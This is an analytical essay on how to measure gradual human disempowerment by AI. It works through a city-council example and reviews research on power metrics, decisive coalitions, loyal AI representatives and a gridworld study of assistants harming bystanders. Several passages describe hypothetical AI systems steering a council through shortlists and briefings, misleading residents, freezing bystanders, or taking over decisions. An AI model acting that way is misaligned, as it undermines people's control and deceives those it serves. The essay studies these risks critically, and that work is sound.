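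That cost may be the main threat to the fallback. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population in which people who stay independent of AI reproduce more slowly but are protected when AI systems fail. If failures are rare enough, natural selection may preserve too little independent ability for people to control AI. The model is about evolution over generations, but city budget cuts could produce the same result much faster. Each year that the AI system works perfectly, the planners look like a waste of money, and the city wouldn't discover that it needed them until after they had gone.

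### What each measure overstates

Goal-attainment power counts the AI system's goodwill as people's own power. The obedient council scores 4 bits whether inspectors and rival suppliers keep the system obedient or it obeys only because its training happened to turn out that way. The system behaves the same in both cities, so the measure gives the same result unless its model of the future includes a chance that the behaviour will change.

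Guaranteed power has the opposite fault, because it ignores reliability. A system that has obeyed every order for twenty years counts the same as one installed yesterday if both could do the same harm. By this standard, almost nobody has power through other people, since a lawyer could deliberately lose a case and a surgeon could deliberately harm a patient. People still sensibly rely on lawyers and surgeons, because such betrayals are rare and can end a career.

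The council's guaranteed power depends largely on what we think the AI system "can" do. The system may be physically able to build the wrong plan, but not without inspectors noticing and stopping the work. Including the inspectors in the calculation raises the council's guaranteed power, but we should include them only if they really could stop the work. A city might test this by occasionally ordering them to do so.

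Measuring only the fallback, meaning what people could still do without a technology, would make them look powerless whenever they depend on one. Without electricity, the city couldn't pump water or run its trams, and hardly any of the sixteen plans would be possible. Yet residents control their lights and heating on an ordinary day. Losing electricity permanently is unlikely, and the supply doesn't determine which plan the city gets. The fallback matters more if a supplier can threaten to cut people off. A council could refuse the supplier's terms if it could still carry out four plans, but might have to accept almost any terms if it could carry out none.

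Changing who plans and who builds shows how the measures differ. In every version of the city below, the AI system currently obeys. Where people build, they work only on plans the council has approved and would notice if the system gave them the wrong plan.

| Plans the council could count on | AI behaves as it does now | AI does its worst | City loses the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI builds, human planners still skilled | 16 | 0 | 4 |
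| AI builds, planners' skills lost | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| People build, human planners still skilled | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| People build, planners' skills lost | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Goal-attainment power is 4 bits in every row. If the AI system does all the building, keeping the planners protects the council if it loses the system, but not if the system is hostile. Human builders protect the council against a hostile system only if the planners can still give them something else to build.

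## Are people still choosing when AI systems shape the options they see?

In the obedient case, the council's 4 bits are worth having only if the councillors see all sixteen plans and understand them. In practice, somebody has to explain the plans and decide which ones reach the meeting, and a city might well ask an AI system to do both. The system's briefings might also change what the councillors want, so the council could vote freely at every meeting and still decide very little.

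### More options than people can handle

A council with sixteen plans in front of it will sometimes pick the wrong one. Heitzig and Potham allow for this with a standard model of imperfect choice, in which β (beta) measures how reliably a person chooses. If the person wants exactly one of k options, the chance of picking it is

p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

When β is 0, the person picks at random, and mistakes become rare as β rises. At a β of 2, the person picks correctly 88% of the time from two options, but only 33% of the time from sixteen.

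The person's power then depends on both the number of options and the chance of choosing correctly:

I = log₂ (k × p^ζ)

As before, a higher ζ penalizes unreliability more. Adding an option raises k but lowers p, and beyond a certain point the loss outweighs the gain. The number of options that gives the person the most power is about

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

At ζ = 2, this comes to about 6 options for a β of 2 and about 19 for a β of 3.

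| Options | Channel capacity | Power if β = 2 | Power if β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 bits | 1.02 bits | 1.60 bits |
| 6 | 2.58 bits | 1.09 bits | 1.94 bits |
| 16 | 4 bits | 0.80 bits | 2.39 bits |
| 19 | 4.25 bits | 0.69 bits | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 6.64 bits | −1.05 bits | 1.51 bits |

*Power is at ζ = 2, with each option as a separate goal.*

A council with a β of 2 therefore loses power when a perfectly obedient AI system increases its options from four plans to sixteen. Its channel capacity doubles, however, because that measure doesn't account for mistakes and so always rises when options are added.

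The ideal number of options shouldn't be taken too literally. A council with a β of 3 and nineteen options gets the plan it wants only 53% of the time. Lowering ζ from 2 to 1.5 also doubles the ideal number. And the model treats every mistake as equally bad, even if the plan the council ordered differs from the one it wanted by a single bus stop.

The council could also get better at choosing. If clearer explanations raised its β from 2 to 3, its power over the sixteen plans would rise from 0.80 bits to 2.39 bits. Cutting the list to six plans without explaining anything would raise its power only to 1.09 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest letting β vary with the situation, which would give an AI system a reason to put people in situations where they choose well.

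Their measure also gives the system a reason to check that people mean what they say. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and each step of delay takes 1% off the value of a goal. If the system acts on the first order, the person's capability is 0.89. If it asks for confirmation once, capability rises to 0.96. Asking twice is slightly worse than asking once, because the person sometimes fails to confirm a correct order and has to start again. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is reasonable for slips, but a councillor who has misunderstood plan 7 will probably confirm it too.

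### Choosing the shortlist

The formula determines the ideal number of options but not which ones to include. If the only goals are the sixteen individual plans, any six of them give the council the same score. An AI system could therefore leave out every conservation plan without lowering the council's measured power.

Heitzig and Potham also sketch a fairer kind of shortlist. A robot labels a few buttons, each with a way it could behave, and the person presses one. To choose the labels, the robot sorts the person's possible goals into groups and finds the behaviour that serves each group best. It then moves each goal to the group whose behaviour serves it best, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. A planning system with two buttons might offer one growth plan and one conservation plan, each chosen to suit as many possible goals as it can. The council would still make the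 main choice, though it would no longer decide the details. It would also have to trust the system's grouping, because the councillors see only the buttons.

Lazar (2025) thinks that AI agents could guide citizens through complicated issues and detect manipulation, but he counts setting the agenda among the core functions that a democracy can't outsource without losing what makes those functions worthwhile. A city that followed him strictly would need people to review every proposal an AI system could produce. If the city lets the system shorten the list, the system gains *agenda control*, which is influence over an outcome through deciding which options people get to choose from.

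### Counting decisive coalitions

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of the nonprofit research institution RAND propose a way to track how decisions pass from people to AI systems. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, and focus on *decisive coalitions*, groups whose agreement is enough to settle a collective choice. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if it would stop being decisive after losing any one member.

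They propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to those. They also describe three ways in which AI can reduce human agency:

- *Human disenfranchisement* means that fewer people take part in decisions.
- *AI enfranchisement* means that AI systems gain decision-making power of their own.
- *Agenda control* means that AI systems shape which alternatives reach the people who decide.

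We can try these ideas on a committee of five people that decides by majority vote. Any three members can settle a choice, so there are 10 minimal coalitions. Including the groups of four and five, there are 16 decisive coalitions.

Suppose the city replaces members with AI systems. After one replacement, 4 of the 10 minimal coalitions are still all human, and after two, only 1 is. After the third, people lose their majority and can't settle anything without an AI system, while the three AI systems can settle everything without people. Throughout, there are 16 decisive coalitions and the minimal ones have three members, so the change shows up only in who belongs to them.

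If the city abolishes two seats instead, three people remain, and any two of them can decide. The coalitions are fewer and smaller, but they still consist only of humans.

Now suppose that all five people keep their seats, but an AI system chooses which two of ten proposals they vote on. Any three people can still decide the vote, so none of the three metrics changes when calculated from the vote alone. But the committee's choice falls from 3.3 bits (ten proposals) to 1 bit (two proposals) once the AI system has picked the pair.

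The count does change if we consider the whole procedure, from the ten proposals to the decision. Even if all five people want proposal 3, they can't have it if the AI system leaves it out, so no group of people is decisive on its own. The AI system and any three people can together secure whichever proposal they like, so each minimal coalition now has four members, including the AI system.

| Committee | Decisive coalitions | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Who they are |
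|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 16 | 10 | 3 | All human |
| Three people and two AI systems | 16 | 10 | 3 | 1 all human, 9 mixed |
| Two people and three AI systems | 16 | 10 | 3 | 9 mixed, 1 all AI |
| Three people, two seats abolished | 4 | 3 | 2 | All human |
| Five people, AI picks the pair, counting only the vote | 16 | 10 | 3 | All human |
| Five people, AI picks the pair, counting the whole procedure | 16 | 10 | 4 | The AI system and three people |

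Even the count for the whole procedure understates the AI system's influence. The system isn't decisive alone, because three people can vote down any one proposal. But if it correctly predicts how the members would vote, it can get proposal 7 chosen by pairing it with one that a majority likes less. It can do the same for at least nine of the ten proposals. At most one proposal can lose to all the others, since two such proposals would each have to lose to the other. In every vote, a human majority still prefers the winner to the alternative.

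Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as democratic governance and military applications. Such a rule would limit how many seats the city could give to AI systems. If officials applied it only to the final vote, it would not address agenda control, because all the voters are already human.

The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. An AI system or a human dictator that decided everything would fit this description. A committee of five people that required unanimity would also fit, because only all five together could settle anything. We therefore have to know who belongs to that coalition before we can say whether people have lost control.

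Moon and Boudreaux treat this end state as irreversible, but the number of coalitions can't establish that by itself. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives practical reasons to expect it: AI systems in control would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly. These reasons are plausible, but their strength depends on the institution. A single AI system could take over the decisions of the city's committee without the change being permanent, as long as voters could still replace the committee and find people able to do its work.

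### How far an agenda setter can go

An agenda setter who can make one proposal after another may have even more influence. Suppose a budget of 100 gives 20 to each of the five committee members' districts, and the agenda setter wants all of it for her own project. She first proposes 25 each for three of the districts and 25 for the project, and those three members vote yes. She then proposes 26 for one of those three districts, 1 each for the two left with nothing, and 72 for the project. This also passes, because three members again gain from it. After two majority votes, four of the five districts have less than they started with.

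Members who saw the second proposal coming might have refused the first. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that foresight alone may not protect them. In its model, an agenda setter who has no vote makes proposals to an odd number of voters, and everyone knows everyone's preferences. If those preferences meet a condition called manipulability, the setter gets her favourite outcome from any starting policy, even though the voters think ahead. Dividing a budget is one kind of problem that can meet this condition.

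The result concerns a single setter who controls every proposal and can adapt to the votes as they come in. A council could avoid this by letting its own members make proposals, or by taking proposals from several sources. It could also keep the AI system from learning how each councillor would vote, although a system that had read years of council minutes might guess their votes well enough.

Councils have always relied on others to set their agendas. The old planning office put only two schemes for a site before the council, and nobody thought this ended self-government. But the councillors could have the planners redraw the schemes, and they had some idea of what else was possible. Boudreaux worries that when an AI system excludes options, people won't know those options existed. If any three committee members could put an excluded proposal back on the ballot, people would regain their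 decisive coalitions, but the members would first have to know what to ask for.

Boudreaux lays out his own ideas before he asks an AI model anything, because he fears he would tend to accept whatever it gave him. A committee could likewise collect its members' proposals before it sees the AI system's shortlist. This would be slower, and the members might not think of the best proposals, but they would at least notice if the system had dropped one of theirs.

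### When people come to want what is on offer

Suppose the AI system shows the councillors all sixteen plans, explains them well and obeys every order, but its briefings over the past year have persuaded them to want plan 7. They order plan 7 and get it. Their goal-attainment power is still 4 bits, because they would have got plan 3 if they had wanted it. Their channel capacity is also 4 bits, because the formula for it doesn't include preferences.

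Heitzig and Potham deliberately leave out people's actual goals, arguing that these change and that nobody can reliably identify or predict them. A system that ignores actual goals also can't harm people by guessing those goals wrongly.

They do suggest a middle course, in which the AI system learns what people probably want and gives those goals more weight. The score would then change when people's goals change, but it could move in the wrong direction. In the discretion case, suppose the AI system always builds plan 1 for growth and plan 9 for conservation. If the council is equally likely to want any of the sixteen plans, its average capability is 2/16. If the system persuades the council to want only plan 1 or plan 9, the average rises to 1 and the score rises by 3 bits, even though the council still has the same two plans to choose from. By this measure, Pettit's prisoner, who frees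 himself by learning to prefer prison, would also gain power.

Even a measure that ignores actual goals needs a list of possible ones. Heitzig and Potham expect to draw this list from language models, which have learned from extensive data about what people want. If AI systems came to write much of what people read, later models might learn goals that AI systems had helped to spread. As an alternative, Heitzig and Potham consider treating every possible state of the world as a goal. Nobody would then have to choose the goals, but the score would still depend on which states count as different, as channel capacity does.

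An AI system that maximized Heitzig and Potham's measure might also mislead people about one another. Suppose residents will save water in a drought only if they expect their neighbours to do so. The system could help them all by falsely saying that most people are already saving. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this kind of manipulation and suggest penalizing the system when people's beliefs about others differ from how those others are likely to behave.

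*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that AI systems can lead a group's opinion. AI agents in the experiment drew human participants towards a consensus that the agents led. Participants were more willing to adopt expressions close to the group's norm and less willing to adopt those they thought came from an AI. This suggests that people may resist influence less when they can't tell where it comes from. A weaker model mostly influenced wording and had less effect on the underlying concepts, because its expressions were inconsistent from round to round. The experiment concerned how people expressed things, so it doesn't show that AI agents can change lasting values.

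*Human empowerment in an AI society*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, would count a change in values as disempowerment if values that people endorse lose their influence over the future. The council's case supports this view. If the AI system could persuade the councillors to want any of the sixteen plans, its choice of briefing determines what the city builds, and the channel from briefings to plans carries 4 bits. What the councillors wanted a year ago makes no difference, so the channel from their earlier wishes to the plans carries 0 bits. The council still has the final say in every decision, but the system can predict the result before the meeting because it chose the briefing that leads to that result.

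But parents, teachers, friends and advertisers all shape what people want, and if every such influence took away power, nobody would ever have had any. Some changes of mind also leave people better able to get what matters to them. A council that gives up a riverside scheme after reading a sound study of flood risk hasn't lost power, and judging it by what it wanted before the study would penalize it for learning. Its earlier wishes may not deserve special respect either, since the councillors may have learned to want only what the old planning office could deliver.

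It seems reasonable to count a change in people's wants as lost power to the extent that it follows the AI system's aims and would have happened regardless of the facts. After an honest flood study, the councillors would have kept the riverside scheme had the river been safe, whereas a manipulative briefing would have led them to drop it either way because that served the system's aims. Many real briefings would fall in between, since a system can steer people by choosing which true statements to include.

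A city could look for this kind of steering by giving some councillors briefings from a different system and comparing what the two groups came to want. The comparison would reveal little if both systems steered councillors the same way. It would also get harder as the city elected councillors who had grown up with AI systems and couldn't say what they would have wanted without them.

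## Would a loyal AI representative for each person keep humanity in control?

Suppose every resident of the city had an AI system loyal to them personally. It would read all three hundred items on the council's agenda, pick out the ones that affected its owner, invest her savings and negotiate for her. Kulveit and colleagues include such AI delegates among their remedies for gradual disempowerment. But Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, expects them to help only marginally, while several critics think loyal AI would remove most of the danger.

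### Copying a rival's strategy

Christiano makes one argument for optimism in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He supposes that unaligned AI (AI that doesn't share human aims) is seeking influence for itself and controls 1% of the world's resources, while people control 99%. If people have loyal AI systems that are just as capable, they can copy whatever the unaligned AI does to gain influence.

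Christiano credits Jessica Taylor with the reasoning behind this. If people are divided into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources and each as effective as the unaligned AI, then none of the hundred competitors has an advantage. Each should expect to end up with about 1% of the influence, so people together should keep about 99%.

The assumption in the title is that people can always find an equivalent strategy. Christiano discusses several ways it could fail. If people couldn't make their AI systems loyal, the unaligned AI would be better at thinking. It might also threaten to kill people, who may be unable to make an equivalent threat because the AI is less fragile.

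Even if the assumption holds, people only keep the shares they have at the start. A loyal representative could invest a worker's savings as well as anyone else's, but if AI systems took her job and she had no savings, it would have nothing to invest. The argument would also work equally well if one family owned almost all of the 99% that people hold.

### Owning the machines

Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he describes as very rough notes, accepts that people will stop earning wages but doubts that AI systems will end up with the money. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, companies can quickly build more computers to run more of them, and competition could push their wages down to their running costs. If wages stayed high anyway, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give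 the proceeds to people.

He also sees no reason why competition would favour AI systems that own property. An owner can compete perfectly well by telling her AI systems to make as much money for her as possible and never checking on them.

Davidson expects people who keep their money to keep their influence over culture, because they will still be the customers. If some people consume things that harm them, he expects others to notice and copy those who are flourishing. Kulveit's second reason for scepticism is that nearly all purely economic solutions ignore where people's preferences come from. If AI systems make most of the culture, they help to form the tastes that customers pay to satisfy, and a loyal representative would buy its owner whatever she had learned to want.

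Because only a small fraction of people own much capital, Davidson's argument leads him to expect an extreme concentration of power among humans. He guesses that everyone losing power even though engineers have solved alignment is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He doesn't derive this figure, but it makes the disagreement clear, since he thinks somebody will remain in control and is concerned with who that will be.

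Suppose one investor owns the city's AI system, which builds whichever of the sixteen plans she orders. If we count everyone in the city as a single agent, people still have 4 bits of empowerment, even though the councillors have none. Any measure that treats "people" as one agent would miss the outcome Davidson considers most likely.

The investor's position is also less secure than it looks. Defenders of the thesis have answered in online discussions that property is worth something only while the state enforces property rights. This is already true, but someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, which she could not do if AI systems did all the work. Davidson's tax has the same weakness, because it relies on governments at a time when they need their citizens less.

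People can also keep a title after losing the power that went with it. In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud asks how kings who once owned everything became figureheads. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, though he has almost no say in how the government spends it. But the history of the monarchy is at least as good an analogy for an open takeover as for a gradual one, because kings noticed they were losing power. Parliament fought a war against Charles I and executed him, and later monarchs had good reason to remember it.

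### Asking the AI for advice

People might avoid all this by asking their AI systems what will happen. In comments on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, critics argued that shareholders and directors would ask for advice before handing over a company, and would reject any arrangement that would leave them powerless. Wanting to keep their own power would be enough to make them do this, even if they didn't cooperate or care about humanity.

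Davidson makes a similar point about the leaders of governments and AI companies. There may be only a few dozen of them, they could all have truthful assistants, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes it easier to keep promises. Duvenaud acknowledges an argument from Ryan Greenblatt and others that AI systems loyal to a person or an organization will at some point start working on the problem of gradual disempowerment on their behalf.

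Duvenaud argues that even fully loyal representatives may fail to solve collective action problems in people's favour. For example, suppose a data centre company offers each of 100 households $10,000 to lease its garden, and each lease costs every household $300 in noise and higher water bills. A household gains $9,700 by signing, whatever its neighbours do, so a loyal representative that can't influence the neighbours should advise it to sign. All 100 households would receive the same advice, and if they all follow it, each receives $10,000 and loses $30,000.

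The representatives might do better by negotiating with one another. They could draft a contract overnight in which every household promised not to lease. A reply to Kulveit's post argues that representatives with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators. But each household would still gain by breaking the contract while the others kept it, so somebody would have to enforce it. Kulveit similarly thinks people need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens, as well as AI systems of their own.

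Competition creates a similar problem for companies. Suppose one company tells its AI systems to make it as powerful as possible, and a rival does the same but insists that its human directors stay in charge. Defenders of the thesis expect the first company to win. Critics answer that the rival's AI systems could pursue power in the same way and still let the directors decide how it is ultimately used, so keeping the directors in charge would put the rival at almost no disadvantage.

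Much depends on whether keeping people in charge sets a company back once or continually. If the two companies start out equal and the rival loses a tenth of its resources to a single delay, it keeps 47% of their combined resources as long as both grow at the same rate. But if checking each new AI system slows the rival's growth from 12% a year to 10%, its share falls to 29% after fifty years and 14% after a hundred. Critics who think researchers can solve alignment once and for all expect something like the first case, but nobody knows yet whether they are right.

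People also have to want honest advice. When Davidson tried to write the most plausible story in which everyone loses power, he imagined about twenty leading AI companies, several rival groups of countries, and a public in which everyone can have a truthful assistant but most people increasingly prefer AI systems that play down long-term risks. More cautious people still invest, but they use AI less and start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected.

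### Companies and governments have representatives too

Kulveit's main objection is that corporations and states would get AI representatives too. He asks us to imagine that people now have 60% of the world's agency, corporations have 20% and states have 20%, though these figures are only illustrations and he doesn't say how anyone would measure agency. He thinks it would be strange to expect an AI system loyal to you and none loyal to the US government or the leading AI companies. Those institutions could also afford much more computing power than individuals could.

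Suppose AI representatives double people's agency and quadruple that of corporations and states. If people start with 60 units of agency and corporations and states with 20 each, people end up with 120 and the other two with 80 each. People can do twice as much as before, but their share of the total has fallen from 60% to 43%.

The falling share becomes a problem when people and institutions want incompatible things. Kulveit's example is a lawsuit against a large corporation. The corporation can already hire better lawyers than you can, but they are human, so you have some chance of outsmarting them. If your cheap AI system faces an expensive one that can think for much longer, Kulveit expects yours to lose.

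He admits that this isn't certain, because there is no good theory of how differences in intelligence affect the bargains that agents reach. His research group tried to study this by having AI systems of different abilities negotiate, but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding. His argument therefore rests on a plausible guess about the results of negotiations that researchers could run today.

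Kulveit also argues that giving everyone equally capable AI systems might not be enough, because corporations may gain more from them than individuals do. A corporation now relies on many people to do its thinking, and they forget things, misunderstand one another and need meetings to coordinate. AI systems working for the same corporation could share information and strategies easily. This would be harder for residents' AI representatives, because they would be working for people who want different things.

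Replies to his post suggest several alternatives. One commenter had proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI system, and that these systems debate in a kind of parliament with fixed rules. Without such rules, the commenter expects rich people to buy faster representatives and reckless people to supervise theirs less, so those who started out powerful and took the most risks would win. The proposal addresses inequality among people, but it depends on the government to run the parliament fairly.

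Another commenter thinks people could escape a society that disempowered them, because technologies such as fusion might let them live in space colonies. That would be a fallback for anyone who could afford a colony. The commenter also suggests that AI systems that valued human lives might look after people as people look after pets. People in that position might be very comfortable, but they would have little say in decisions such as where they live.

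A representative that a large AI company trained and ran might be loyal to the company first. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt (2025) proposes that governments require AI developers to give other firms deep access to their models. These firms could then compete to adapt the models to different users' interests, and developers wouldn't have to release the models to everyone. This would make it easier to find a loyal representative, but it wouldn't give residents as much computing power as a corporation has.

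### Would people let it happen?

*Why do we need social singularity?* argues that gradual scenarios describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process down, a gap that affects both sides of this dispute. In these scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In reality, people might campaign against AI, countries might adopt it at very different speeds, and individuals might resist simply because they dislike being pushed.

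The paper adds that expectations can have effects of their own. A false rumour that a bank is about to fail can make customers withdraw their money, and the bank then fails. Fear of advanced AI could likewise cause a political upheaval before AI systems can do what people fear.

This critique is a good reason to doubt forecasts of a smooth decline, but a weaker objection to the mechanism behind them, because opposition needs leverage and workers lose theirs once AI systems can replace them. Resistance would therefore be most effective early, when the losses are small and fewer people are likely to be alarmed. The critique also does little to weaken Kulveit's argument about representatives, because he asks whether they would be enough if everyone had one. It also counts against Davidson's future, because people without capital may not quietly accept a world that a few owners control.

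### When an assistant gets in someone else's way

A representative can also take options away from people it doesn't work for. Yang and colleagues tested this in simulated five-by-five grids, each containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that worked only for the user. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal square and received a new goal when they arrived. Boxes blocked some routes, and the assistant could move them.

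The researchers trained some assistants to increase the user's effective empowerment, which is how much her actual behaviour affects where she ends up. They trained others to help her reach her goal. Neither objective included the bystander. The researchers called the bystander disempowered if the bystander's effective empowerment was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

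They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. The table gives the proportion in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to help with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

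The training objective made no statistically significant difference for the two weaker assistants, but it mattered a great deal for the strongest, which could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-helping assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and stopped them. The assistant trained to empower the user had less reason to do so, because the calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random. If this explanation is right, that assistant's better record came from a modelling assumption and not from concern for the bystander.

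The assistant caused some of the harm by doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The user's goal never appeared in that corner, so the assistant had no reason to move the box. A city's representatives could leave someone stuck in the same way if nobody with a representative needed what was blocking her.

As a remedy, the researchers trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 other layouts. In 106 of these, the assistant trained to increase only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and had no significant effect in the rest. The bystander reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer, so a customer choosing between the two assistants would have a reason to buy the one trained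 only for the user.

The percentages don't measure how often real assistants would harm bystanders. The program that generated the layouts chose starting positions where boxes could trap the user, and any drop in the bystander's empowerment counted, however small. The baseline was a random assistant, which may itself have moved boxes into or out of the bystander's way. The empowerment estimate also covered only the next three steps, with everyone else moving at random. It therefore measured the bystander's freedom in the positions the assistant created more than how the assistant would respond to the bystander's next move.

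The bystander also had no assistant and never changed tactics. If a million residents each had a representative, every resident would be a bystander to 999,999 of them. Those representatives might block one another or negotiate, and we can't tell which from the experiment. But it does show that an assistant loyal to its user, with no hostile aims, can still reduce someone else's control.

### Adding up people's power

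Adding two people's scores, as that remedy does, can hide how unequal they are. If Ana has 8 bits and Ben has none, their total is higher than if they had 3 each. The sum can also count the same options twice, as it did for the council and its obedient AI system.

Heitzig and Potham combine individual scores in a way that gives most weight to the least powerful. Their aggregate is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

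Here I is a person's goal-attainment power, and the sum runs over everyone in the population. The parameter ξ (xi) is greater than 0 and sets how strongly the measure penalizes inequality. Each person's term shrinks as their power grows, so someone who is already powerful has little effect on the total. The term is 1 for a person with no power.

The table applies the formula to Ana and Ben with ξ set to 1.

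| | Ana | Ben | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before they have representatives | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits | 1.00 |
| Both have good representatives | 3 bits | 3 bits | 6 bits | 2.00 |
| Ana's representative is much better | 6 bits | 1 bit | 7 bits | 0.96 |
| Ana owns everything | 8 bits | 0 bits | 8 bits | −0.01 |
| AI systems decide everything | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | −1.00 |

In the third row, Ana has gained 4 bits and Ben has lost only 1, but P is slightly lower than before they had representatives. In the fourth row, giving Ana more power would bring P closer to 0 but never above it, because Ben would still have nothing.

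Heitzig and Potham prove a more general result about a person's last bit. If several people have 1 bit each and one of them loses it, no gain to k of the others can make up for the loss as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. This protects a person against gains to one other when ξ is 1, and against gains to 1,023 others when ξ is 10. To protect everyone's last bit against gains to eight billion people, ξ would have to be about 33.

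They acknowledge that this much concern for inequality may seem extreme, and defend it on the grounds that individuals have certain minimal rights. But at a ξ of 33, one unconscious patient whose power nobody could raise would dominate the result. If everyone else's power rose from 2 bits to 12, P would rise by less than a billionth of a bit.

P also falls as the population grows. When ξ is 1, P is 1 for two people with 2 bits each and about −18 for a million people with 2 bits each. Anyone who used P to track a civilization over time would have to correct for this, for example by averaging the terms instead of adding them.

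Under the formula, extreme concentration of power among humans is practically the same as losing everything to AI, which matters for the dispute between Davidson and Kulveit. Suppose one person in a city of a million has 12 bits and everyone else has none. P is about −19.93. If AI systems take over and that person loses her power too, P falls by roughly a millionth of a bit. If we instead treated all the people as one agent, they would have at least 12 bits in the first case and none in the second.

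Each answer has some merit. A resident with no power may not care whether a billionaire or an AI system makes the decisions. But someone who wants to know whether any human could still change course needs to distinguish the two, so a single number for humanity's empowerment isn't enough.

### Options that nobody has alone

P depends only on individual scores, so it leaves out most of what people can do by acting together. Suppose, for example, that a million and one voters choose between two parties. To calculate one voter's power, Heitzig and Potham average over all the goals the others might have, which here amounts to assuming that the others vote at random. The chance that they split evenly is about 0.08%, so a voter has a 50.04% chance of getting the party she wants.

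If the city replaced the election with a coin toss, that probability would fall to 50%. With the unreliability penalty ζ set to 2, each voter would lose about 0.002 bits. P would fall by the same amount when ξ is 1, because an equal loss to everyone lowers P by the size of one person's loss. Yet the voters as a group would lose all their power to choose which party wins.

The same applies to strikes, boycotts and protests, which hardly anyone can carry out alone. An AI system that maximized P might therefore do little to protect them. The omission also affects how we would judge loyal representatives. Their most valuable service could be helping a million people agree on something and act on it, but that might barely change P.

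Heitzig and Potham suggest in a footnote that we could remedy this by defining a group's collective power by the goals its members could attain together, and then basing P on the power of every group as well as every individual. Thirty people can form more than a billion groups, so in practice someone would have to choose which ones to include. A residents' association and a trade union seem easy to accept. A corporation is also a group of people acting together, but counting its power as human power would add it to the people's 60% in Kulveit's example, even though he argues that corporations may use their AI systems against people.

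## Which measures would register disempowerment, and which only rising capability?

To find out whether its residents are losing control, a city needs a measure that falls when they do and doesn't rise merely because their AI systems have improved. The measure doesn't have to add up the residents' power perfectly. We can test each candidate measure by applying it to four ways the same city could develop.

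### Four courses for the same city

Before the council delegates anything, it can have any of four plans built. An AI system then raises the number of possible plans to sixteen, and the city takes one of these courses:

- In the *assisted city*, the council can order any of the sixteen plans, and the AI system draws up the one it ordered. Human planners stay in practice and could still draw up the original four by themselves.
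- In the *discretion city*, the council signs a ten-year contract that lets it choose only between growth and conservation. The AI system picks one of the eight plans under the chosen mandate.
- In the *dependent city*, the AI system obeys just as it does in the assisted city, but the human planners have lost their skills.
- In the *shortlist city*, the AI system picks two of the sixteen plans, and the council votes for one of them.

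To isolate the effect of each change, suppose the planners keep their skills everywhere except in the dependent city. In all four cities, people do the building and refuse to build anything the council's decision doesn't allow.

| | Assisted city | Discretion city | Dependent city | Shortlist city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reachability (was 4 plans) | Rises to 16 | Rises to 16 | Rises to 16 | Rises to 16 |
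| People's channel capacity (was 2 bits) | Rises to 4 | Falls to 1 | Rises to 4 | Falls to 1 |
| Goal-attainment power (was 2 bits) | Rises to 4 | Falls to 1 or −2 | Rises to 4 | Falls to 1 or −2 |
| Guaranteed power (was 4 plans) | Stays at 4 | Falls to 0 | Falls to 0 | Falls to 0 |
| Fallback (was 4 plans) | Stays at 4 | Stays at 4 | Falls to 0 | Stays at 4 |
| Decisive coalitions (were all human) | Stay all human | AI system joins | Stay all human | Stay all human in the vote, but AI system joins in the whole procedure |

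*Channel capacity treats the AI system as part of people's environment. Guaranteed power and the fallback are the number of plans the council could count on. Goal-attainment power is at ζ = 2, with each plan as a separate goal. It falls to 1 if the AI system always favours the same plans and to −2 if it picks at random.*

Joint reachability rises to sixteen plans in every city, because none of the four arrangements makes the AI system less capable. A city that published this figure every year would report the same success whether its council had kept control or lost it. Many ordinary statistics, such as the number of projects finished, have the same fault. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on LessWrong, criticizes proposals to track gradual disempowerment through AI adoption on similar grounds. Everyone using AI to write their code could mean that people have lost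 something important or just that they are getting more done.

A commenter on the post asks whether the people of the Culture, a society in Iain Banks's science fiction, are empowered, or pets, or both. They have no actual power over the Minds, the AI systems that run their society. If the Minds grant nearly every request, the people would score very high on goal-attainment power but close to zero on guaranteed power.

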